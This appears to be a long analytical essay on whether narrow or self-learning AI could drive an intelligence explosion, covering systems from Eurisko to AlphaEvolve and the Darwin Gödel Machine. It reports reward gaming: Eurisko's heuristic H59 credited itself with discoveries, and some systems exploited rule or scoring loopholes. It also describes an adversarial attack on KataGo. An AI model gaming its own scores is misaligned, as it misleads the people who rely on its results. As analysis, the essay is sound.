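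One heuristic was to loosen any concept that had very few examples. When AM tested random pairs of sets for equality, it found few equal pairs, so it loosened "equal" to "has the same length", which led to the natural numbers. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, so AM examined numbers with very few divisors and created a concept for those with exactly two, which its user renamed "primes". In a couple of hours it defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known in mathematics. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

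The longer AM ran, the less its heuristics helped. Its concepts moved further from the sets it began with, but the heuristics stayed the same. Lenat concluded that the program needed heuristics for creating and changing heuristics.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program, Eurisko, that stores heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so a heuristic for changing concepts can also change heuristics. One heuristic recommended generalising any heuristic that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to a heuristic called H12 by replacing an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version passed a quick relevance test much more often, but it passed the full test no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one it kept permanently, against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This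 is recursive improvement on a very small scale, because the program learned something about how to learn.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The program simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into design rules for the next fleet. Most people entered the 1981 national tournament with about 20 large ships, each carrying a huge gun. Eurisko's 96 ships were mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and they won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

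Eurisko found loopholes in the rules more than principles of naval design. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He typed in 146 concepts to describe the game, Traveller. Over roughly 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every 12 hours, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. But he was not an expert at Traveller, and he told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played it by hand.

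Eurisko did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none of the heuristics was a powerful rule specific to mathematics. Lenat had also made it possible for Eurisko to edit the control code that selected its tasks, but its edits always caused bugs.

Another problem was that Eurisko could change how it scored itself. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. He found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for the program to change.

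### Why they ran out of steam

Learning new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown emphasise representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas.

AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Many mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp, so a small edit to one often produces another. For example, replacing one word turns the definition of "a set of sets" into the definition of "a list of lists". But AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits to code that long rarely produce anything useful.

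Heuristics had this problem from the start, because Lenat had written them as blocks of code that averaged 60 lines. Edits to these blocks were almost always useless or harmful. He gradually divided the blocks among many specialised slots until each piece was about three lines long, and the edits began to work. But keeping the edits useful required about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics that Eurisko found.

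*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), a preliminary working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives another explanation. Haase partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko, and concluded that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts to form the next ones. The heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers did not allow this. It could recognise only a few patterns in lists, and the "numbers" it created were lists of identical marks with no further structure for it to work on, so AM used it only once. Lenat supplied the idea that the lists were numbers when he named them.

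Both diagnoses are plausible, but neither was tested much. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. Lenat did keep working on the problem for years, which Haase thought unusual in AI. But Lenat admitted that using his conclusions to explain AM and Eurisko was circular, since he had drawn them from those same programs.

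Hall saw the same ceiling in genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection. The more complex a structure is, the more ways there are to change it, and the smaller the share of changes that help. He pointed out that this reasoning should also apply to evolution, which ought to have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, some method must exist for keeping the search manageable as complexity grows. This is a good reason not to treat AM's ceiling as a law of nature, though it doesn't identify the method.

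### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, avoided the problem of hand-made representations by using a neural network, which forms its own internal features during training. The program had the rules of Go but no human games to learn from. Its network takes a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

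1. **Search.** The program explores 1,600 continuations from the current position, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far in the search.
2. **Self-play.** It chooses a move according to how often the search explored each one, and continues against itself until the game ends. The rules determine the winner.
3. **Retraining.** The learning algorithm adjusts the network to predict the search's preferences and the winner of the game.
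4. **Selection.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

Apart from a small penalty that discourages very large weights, the retraining step minimises

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over every move a

z is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it. π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The first term is smallest when the prediction matches the result, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

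The loop works because searching ahead makes the program stronger than its network alone. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave the final program an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. The network can therefore always learn from results better than its own, and those results improve as the network does because the search uses the network.

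The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A version with a larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, which was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee, by 89 games to 11.

DeepMind's AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the training games. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Although the method worked across board games, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi.

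MuZero, from 2019, learned to predict the rewards, good moves and likely results that would follow from an action, and searched using those predictions instead of the game's rules. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games. But it still needed the real game to respond to its moves and supply a score.

### Why the loop levels off

A stronger Go player produces better training games, so the loop contains real feedback. But self-play improves only the play, not the learning algorithm. The engineers decided to try a larger network, and AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go did not help them design it.

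The network also learns less from the search once it can predict what the search will recommend. Go is a finite game, so perfect play exists and no learner can go beyond it. A program could stop improving well before it reaches perfect play if its network is too small or its games never include the positions it needs to learn from.

The loop also depends on practice that is accurate and uses few resources. One of Lenat's conditions for automated discovery was that the program must be able to carry out experiments or simulate them. He warned that a program can't get beyond the knowledge built into its simulator. If the simulator follows Newton's physics, the program might rediscover Newton's laws but would not find Einstein's. This doesn't matter in Go, because the rules fully define the game. But a simulator of the economy or a living cell leaves things out, and a program trained in it could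 become very good at exploiting the omissions, much as Eurisko did with the crew rule.

Even in Go, self-play failed to expose some weaknesses. In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned by self-play. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games without being good at Go in general. Its main trick was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to prevent their capture. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

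Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024, including repeated training against such attackers and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. KataGo remained far stronger than people in ordinary games, but the results show that a player can still have a serious weakness after millions of games against itself, because if it never exploits a mistake in those games, it doesn't learn to avoid making it.

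### Language models that set their own problems

In mathematics and programming, as in board games, a computer can check many of the answers. In 2025 several research groups used such checks to let language models write their own practice problems.

Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero uses one model both to set and to solve short programming problems. Given a program and an input, the model may have to predict the output. It may have to work out an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter, which runs the code, checks the answers. The problem-setter's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

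reward = 1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if every attempt fails

A problem earns no reward if it is impossible or if the solver always gets it right. The best problems are hard ones that the solver sometimes gets right, so the problems become harder as the solver improves. A seven-billion-parameter model gained about ten percentage points on average across coding and mathematics tests, and it improved at mathematics even though it had practised only on code.

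Huang and colleagues' R-Zero removes the interpreter. One copy of a model sets mathematics questions, and another answers each question several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the setter gets the highest reward when about half of the answers agree. A four-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But majority voting measures only how much the model's answers agree, and the majority was right less often as the questions became harder. Its accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the solver was increasingly training on wrong answers.

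A successor, SPICE, gives the problem-setter documents that the solver cannot see. Liu and colleagues designed it this way because a model that invents both questions and answers can reinforce its own errors, and a setter that knows no more than the solver soon runs out of challenging questions. The documents help with both problems, but they also reintroduce outside knowledge, much of it written by people.

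These systems are less self-taught than names like "Zero" suggest, because each began with a model that had already learned from a huge amount of human text. The "zero" refers only to the later training. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters in the Absolute Zero experiments, and larger ones might get further. Still, as in Go, people write the algorithm that learns from the practice. Unlike a Go system, a language model already has a wide range, so practice in one field can improve its work in others. These systems are therefore a less clear case of self-learning alone than AlphaGo Zero.

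### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a sudden take-off in which one AI project outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on large amounts of specialised knowledge and on components from many companies. On that view, no single project could get very far ahead by finding a better basic design.

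Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence against this. DeepMind built a stronger program by discarding all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, but AlphaGo Zero needed only a single network and no hand-made features. DeepMind also didn't depend on a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human player.

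He acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not general and did not improve itself recursively. He thought this strengthened the case, because it meant that something resembling foom could happen without either. He had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. He also anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system where a program can learn everything from self-play. He argued that if safety depends on the real world being much harder to learn than Go, people should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

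Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more useful tool. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most real problems still require complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. For a small project to overtake the world, its abilities would have to grow faster than everyone else's across a range of tasks about as wide as the economy. A single innovation could make this possible only if it helped with most of those tasks, and Hanson thought innovations that large were very unlikely. He accepted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

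A commenter on Hanson's reply thought he gave the evidence too little weight, because AlphaGo Zero had replaced several complicated parts with one simple part rather than just adding another tool to the collection. If that kept happening at higher levels, AI systems could become more capable without becoming more complicated. Hanson agreed that such a long-run trend would be relevant evidence, as would a discovery that the human brain is simple and uniform. Another commenter, quoting Yudkowsky, noted that Go had not been a competitive industry. Jumps may be larger in a field where few companies have already taken the easy gains.

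Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaGo Zero's first version needed about 27 such lifetimes of games. It learned quickly because it could play games quickly. By Chollet's measure, which rates learners lower the more experience they need, it was much less efficient than a person. This weakens the comparison between three days and several centuries. In medicine or engineering, where an experiment may take weeks and cost a great deal, a learner that needs millions of attempts would not have this speed advantage.

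Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. One fairly simple training method now produces systems that can write, translate and program, which fits Yudkowsky's view of simple designs better than Hanson's. But the method worked by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Yudkowsky's conclusion about speed from AlphaGo Zero seems right for fields where practice is easy to generate and there is a clear score, but Hanson's objection to generalizing from Go to the whole economy still holds.

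### What a specialist can reach

In an ordinary field, self-learning alone can produce a superhuman specialist, and very quickly if practice takes few resources and there is a reliable rule for scoring the results. Without those conditions, the specialist may stall early or learn to exploit flaws in its simulator or scoring. Either way, its progress stays within the field.

Some specialists affect AI development indirectly. Lenat also used Eurisko to search for three-dimensional chip designs, and it found a compact device that performs two logical operations at once. Better chips can speed up all computing, including AI research. But only about one in 500 plausible candidates was useful, and an expert at Stanford had to work out how to build the designs in hardware. Even a perfect chip designer would leave the rest of the work on AI to others, so progress would still depend on how fast they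 worked. This argument is much weaker for a specialist in AI research, because the skill it improves is making better AI.

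## A narrow system whose one field is AI research

A system that can't diagnose an illness, draft a contract or mend a tap might still be able to build a better AI researcher than itself. This is the hardest case for the claim that an intelligence explosion needs general ability. Whether it refutes the claim depends on how much AI research draws on other fields and on what the resulting systems could do outside AI.

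### Automating the AI researcher

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA), which can do every task in AI research and development, from posing a question to testing the finished model. They could therefore replace any remote worker at a company that develops leading AI, but they needn't do physical jobs such as replacing faulty chips in a data centre. They need skill in law or medicine only if AI research requires it.

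The argument that ASARA could start a software intelligence explosion keeps the amount of hardware fixed. Software here includes a model's design, its training algorithm and its training data. It also includes scaffolding, the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or split a job into steps. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company trains an ASARA system and still has the computers it used for the training.
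2. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so those computers can run a huge number of copies. In 2025 Forethought put the figure at probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model, and expected many millions within a few years.
3. The copies do far more AI research than the human staff did. The efficiency of AI software had been doubling about every six months, and it might now double every month or two.
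4. More efficient software lets the same computers run more copies, or better ones, which carry out the next round of research.
5. If the returns to research are high enough, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

The number of copies could at first overstate how much work they can do. Some models do better when they think for longer, and the first ASARA systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Forethought expects better software to reduce this time soon afterwards.

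The argument mentions no ability outside AI research. Forethought's analysis of the types of intelligence explosion lists the jobs that AI would have to take over for each kind of loop. Better software requires only the work of AI researchers, such as OpenAI's technical staff. Better chips also require the work of researchers at companies like Nvidia and TSMC, and making more chips also requires mining, transport and construction.

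Forethought expects the software loop to close first because the work is entirely virtual, and because AI companies can study their own staff at work and generate the training data themselves. In chip development, by contrast, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and researchers need physical experiments to test ideas.

### Drexler's narrow services

An intelligence explosion may not require any single system to master all of AI research. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, meaning tasks that programs perform for people or other programs. One service might develop training algorithms, while others write benchmarks, search for better network designs or lay out chips. Drexler calls these tasks "loosely coupled" and says that none of them requires universal competence.

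Drexler argues that if machines can take over any given set of human tasks, they can take over any task in AI research, and eventually all of them. As they do, the feedback loop gradually speeds up. No program has to rewrite itself, because the development system as a whole improves. He thinks that packing all the skills into one self-transforming agent would make the engineering harder without improving the results.

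Drexler also separates learning from competence, as developers do when they freeze a model's weights. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. On his account, no single component needs to be general or to teach itself, although the collection has both properties. Hall similarly thought the scientific community could be universal even if none of its members was.

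The services model is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because the full set of services is general by Drexler's own definition. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and the set includes the service of developing new services. He disagrees with the usual argument about where the generality is and when it arrives, since it could be a product of automated AI research instead of a precondition for it.

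Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) reads Drexler as more cautious about automation. In its account, each research service solves certain problems, and human researchers still have to apply the results and build something new. Automating every part would be possible in theory but nobody's first choice. If so, people would still determine how fast research advances. Drexler himself expected basic research to need relatively little human guidance, with people more closely involved in applications. But the review does point out that deciding which of many partial results to combine is hard to split off as a separate task, because it requires understanding all of them.

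*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. His report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. In practice, an AI coding specialist is usually a general language model with extra training and tools. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* extends the idea of combining services to language models. This preserves the overall structure, but many of the "narrow" services now contain a broad model.

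### How much outside knowledge AI research needs

Whether a narrow system could do AI research depends on the particular task.

| Task | What the researcher does | Knowledge needed from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writes and repairs the programs that train, run and test models | Little beyond software engineering |
| Running experiments | Starts training runs, looks for faults and reads the results | Statistics and some knowledge of hardware |
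| Choosing questions | Decides which ideas deserve scarce computing time | Some mathematics and science, and a view of what the model is for |
| Making training data | Collects, writes and checks examples and practice tasks | The subject of the data, such as medicine for medical cases |
| Judging results | Decides whether a new model is better than the old one | The subject of the test, and what users want |

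A narrow system is well suited to coding and running experiments, because programs leave a complete written record and a computer can test whether they work. Choosing research questions is harder to teach because the outcome may take months to appear, but most of the relevant knowledge still comes from the field of AI.

Making data and judging results both require knowledge from outside AI research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites an account by Mechanize, a company that sells practice environments to AI developers. One of its engineers typically spends a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. The engineer has to understand the task that the model failed at, which may have nothing to do with AI. For judging results, Forethought uses ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 to hold helpful conversations, as an example of progress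 that is very difficult to measure. A researcher who didn't know what people want from a conversation could hardly have told whether the change was an improvement.

A loop could avoid most of this if its only goal were better AI research. Its training data would consist of code, experiments and papers about AI, and each new system would be judged by how well it built the next. All five tasks would stay within one field. It isn't clear that this would work, because the models that now write good code first learned from a very broad range of text, and nobody knows how much of that breadth a good AI researcher needs. Such a loop might also produce systems useful only for building their successors.

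### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user first supplies three things: a description of the problem, a starting program with the changeable parts marked, and an evaluation function that scores any proposed solution. The program then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with others to serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
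2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces many ideas, and a slower one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, occasionally provides better ones.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program on easy tests, then on harder ones if the results are promising.
4. It stores promising programs with their scores, so that later edits can build on them.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports several improvements to Google's own computing. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one of the main routines in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Another routine, which many language models use, ran up to 32.5% faster. AlphaEvolve did in days of automated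 experiments the kind of work that had taken experts weeks.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helps make its own successors when it speeds up Gemini's training. But the effect is small. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, so a 1% cut saves less than a day. Recovering 0.7% of Google's computing capacity is valuable at that scale, but it doesn't make the next 0.7% noticeably easier to find.

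The system has since spread within Google and to other companies. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes it as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google offered businesses a private preview in December 2025 and made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) that Google later updated.

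The 2026 results also extend well beyond computing. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also improved a model for a problem in running power grids, which then found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. So one method of improving programs can work in different fields, if someone can supply data and a reliable score for each new problem.

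Supplying a way to score attempts can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, also describes a process in which a programmer first provides expert instructions, starting code and an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that requires experiments by hand, because AlphaEvolve could not score its own attempts at them.

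An example from AI research shows why people stay involved after the run begins. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between a standard design and the best possible performance. But results on data it had not optimised for sometimes lagged behind the scores it was maximising. The researchers would run it on a small scale, find out why the results and scores differed, fix the set-up and run it again.

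### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve usually works on programs other than itself, but the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It checks its changes with tests, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started the system with one simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

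In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the new agent on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. Agents with mediocre scores stayed in the archive too, because one of their features might be useful several generations later.

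The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long documents and a procedure for reviewing their own work. The system did worse when each round built only on the latest agent. It also did worse when the original agent made all the changes, which is modest evidence of recursion because the improved agents appear to have been better at making further improvements.

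Still, Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a basic agent, which left plenty of easy gains. The language model never changed, so better tools could only help it make fuller use of the abilities it already had. They also assumed that a higher score on coding problems means a greater ability to improve oneself. That is reasonable when self-improvement means editing a program, but designing a new training method also takes other skills.

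Successors have changed several parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for whole lines of descent rather than only each agent's own score, because an agent that solves problems well may still produce poor successors. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a problem, so it doesn't need a separate phase of self-improvement. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several newer relatives of AlphaEvolve, including K-Search and KernelFoundry, which both write fast routines for AI hardware.

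In both of the 2025 systems, people supplied most of the loop apart from proposing and testing changes.

| Part of the loop | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Scoring | People write the test; a language model can help grade | People wrote the benchmarks |
| Starting program | People | People |
| Proposing changes | Language models | The agent, using a language model |
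| Testing changes | Automatic | Automatic |
| Search procedure | People designed it | People designed it, and the agent can't change it |
| Training the language model | Google's staff, with slightly faster code from AlphaEvolve | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Both systems also use general language models, so neither is entirely narrow, and AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models. FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, gained nothing from larger models, but it edited only 10 to 20 lines of code at a time. These systems therefore show that AI can automate some narrow tasks in AI research, but they are poor evidence that a system with narrow abilities could automate all of it.

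### The Goodhart Singularity

Even if AI research became fully automatic, the resulting systems might be good at little else. Tom Reed made this case in May 2026. He named it after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. His argument has five steps:

1. Skill needs practice. Reed thinks that AI systems get good at the things they have practised, and that recent training has improved skills piece by piece without raising ability across the board.
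2. AI companies lack the data for practising most things. The internet contains plenty of writing about how to negotiate or run a business, but few records of every step that someone took and how it turned out. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work itself.
3. Greater sample efficiency, meaning learning more from each example, can't fix this. If a field has no relevant data, a system that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing.
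4. Simulation can't fix it either. Automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation is realistic if they don't understand the task. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For instance, nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until it goes on sale.
5. The missing data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

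An isolated data centre of AI researchers would then seem to be approaching superintelligence because its test scores kept rising, even though its systems lacked much of the ability the tests were meant to measure. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automated graders accept. Because test scores can be this unreliable for software, he sees little hope for a test of whether a new model would make a good president.

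He claims only that automated research won't quickly produce superintelligence across all fields, not that superintelligence is impossible. He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. But AlphaEvolve's users had to spend a lot of time finding measures that rewarded what they wanted, which fits his worry about scores.

### Whether better learners carry over

A natural reply is that AI research produces learning methods as well as skills, and that learning methods transfer more easily to other fields. Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind most language models, mainly for translation, and developers now use it for images, sound and protein structures. Automated researchers might similarly invent a method that lets a system learn an unfamiliar job from a few attempts. By Chollet's definition, such a system would be highly intelligent even before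 it knew anything about the job.

Reed anticipates this, and doubts that researchers in a data centre could find an excellent learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. He points out that evolution had such a set. But a method that works on one set of problems can evidently work on very different ones too. Human learning evolved among people who hunted, gathered and lived in small groups, and it turned out to work for calculus and software.

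AI companies could also test for this inside the data centre. For example, they could remove all chemistry from a model's training data and see which learning method masters a chemistry textbook with the fewest worked problems. Repeating the test with other subjects would favour methods that cope with new fields in general. But every subject used this way would have written material and answers that a computer can check, so success in chemistry exercises might be weak evidence that a method could learn to manage a factory.

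Reed's point about multiplying by zero is less persuasive, because few fields have no relevant data at all. A medical student reads a great deal before treating anyone, which reduces the need for practice but doesn't remove it. A more efficient learner could get more from the same books and then need fewer patients. It's unclear how much practice this would save, but the amount probably varies a lot between fields, and Reed treats most of them alike.

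Practice may also be quicker for AI than for people. Reed expects practice to take laborious interaction with the world, one event after another. But as Drexler observed, AI systems can pool their experience. Many copies work in parallel, a central service learns from all of them, and every copy then receives the update. Ten thousand copies doing office work for a month would gather more than 800 years of experience. Pooling would help most with common jobs that give quick feedback, and much less with a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

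Reed accepts that an AI company could collect such experience itself, perhaps by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Progress would still depend, as he says, on the speed and cost of doing things in the physical world, but no longer on thousands of other businesses choosing to adopt AI.

### A runaway inside AI research

Given these replies, Reed can still plausibly claim that there will be a delay, longer in some fields than in others. His argument is much weaker against an intelligence explosion inside AI research. Reed himself exempts programming from the shortage of data, and AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own coding tools. They can observe every step of their research and its results. If a system used that experience to build better AI researchers at an increasing pace, it would meet the definition of an intelligence explosion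 even if it could do no useful work in a hospital.

Goodhart's law could still slow such a loop. A closed loop can measure its own progress fairly well on goals that are hard to fake, such as training a model to the same standard with half the computing power. Other goals, such as better judgement about which experiments to run, require tests that a system might learn to pass without acquiring the ability. Forethought considers new capabilities much more important than gains in efficiency. If that is right, a closed loop is most reliable at checking the less important improvements.

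The effects outside AI would reach mathematics and computer security sooner than medicine and manufacturing. Mathematics and computer security need skills close to those the system already practises, and much of the work in them is easy to check. In medicine and manufacturing, the system would first need experience, or the ability to learn from very little of it. Even an AI that could do only AI research might quickly change the rest of the world if people used it to build specialists for other fields and supplied the data.

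A narrow system might be able to start an intelligence explosion that only a more general one could continue. Once the easy software improvements ran out, further progress could depend on better chips and then on more factories, both of which involve work in the physical world.

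## Generality without self-learning

A leading language model can help with a tax return, a poem or a faulty program, but it doesn't get better at these tasks after a month of doing them. If an intelligence explosion needs both general ability and self-learning, such models can speed up research, but the pace of research will still depend on people. That prediction would be wrong if a model could make up for not learning in use by helping to build its successor.

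### What models can learn while in use

As of October 2026, no widely used language model appears to make lasting changes to its own weights while in use. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a mid-2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, describes leading models as frozen after training. Their apparent memory of a user comes from stored notes.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned across the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (from around the start of 2026), the brain avoids this because the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers can reduce forgetting in a network by mixing old material into the new training,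 but that makes each update slower and more expensive. The problem may get worse as models grow, according to research cited in *CLaaS* (2026).

Developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. If every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually make it forget its training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the biggest drawback of continual learning in a released model is the loss of certification, not the computing required. Companies test the models they rely on, pay people to attack them and increasingly get outside approval. These tests and approvals apply to one exact set of weights, so even a helpful change can invalidate them.

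Developers therefore mostly rely on workarounds. One is to lengthen the context, which is the text a model can take into account at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, or fragments of words, which is roughly 25 novels. Another is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the context. A third is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the main weights unchanged and trains small extra layers that together take up about as much memory as a short phone video. LoRA works well for small updates, but not for large changes in skill.

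Saved lessons can clearly improve an agent's performance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with fixed weights that could use a store of feedback from earlier work. On 23 of the tasks, with four attempts at each, an agent running on Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without the store and 22 of 92 with it. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19. Both agents still failed more than three-quarters of the time with the store.

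Researchers have built systems that do change their weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes study notes, and the software then trains the model on them. The model earns a reward when the training helps it answer questions about the passage without seeing it. It answered 47% of questions correctly after training on its notes, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model was trained on new passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones.

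Google's Titans, from December 2024, puts a small memory network beside the main model. The memory network updates its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning, a brain-inspired design in which some parts of a network change faster than others. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, trains a second network to produce LoRA layers directly from a document, so the model can learn the document's contents without a separate round of training. CLaaS comes closest to learning on the job, because it adjusts a model's weights using feedback on the model's work. It also stores past experience so that it can train on the same events more than once.

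*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) ran the simplest test of such methods, adding facts one at a time to weights that earlier updates had already changed. Models were better at using a fact in unfamiliar questions if they had trained on varied examples of it instead of repetitions. After a model stopped giving the right answer, that answer sometimes remained more probable than before the model learned it, so some forgotten facts may be recoverable. But single facts are much simpler than what an employee learns in a year, such as which of a company's procedures matter and why an earlier project failed.

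### An employee who never gains experience

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that this limitation matters. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated their work about five out of ten. His human editors also started with weaknesses, but they noticed what his audience liked and kept improving. If he rewrote a model's bad paragraph, its next suggestion was often good, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

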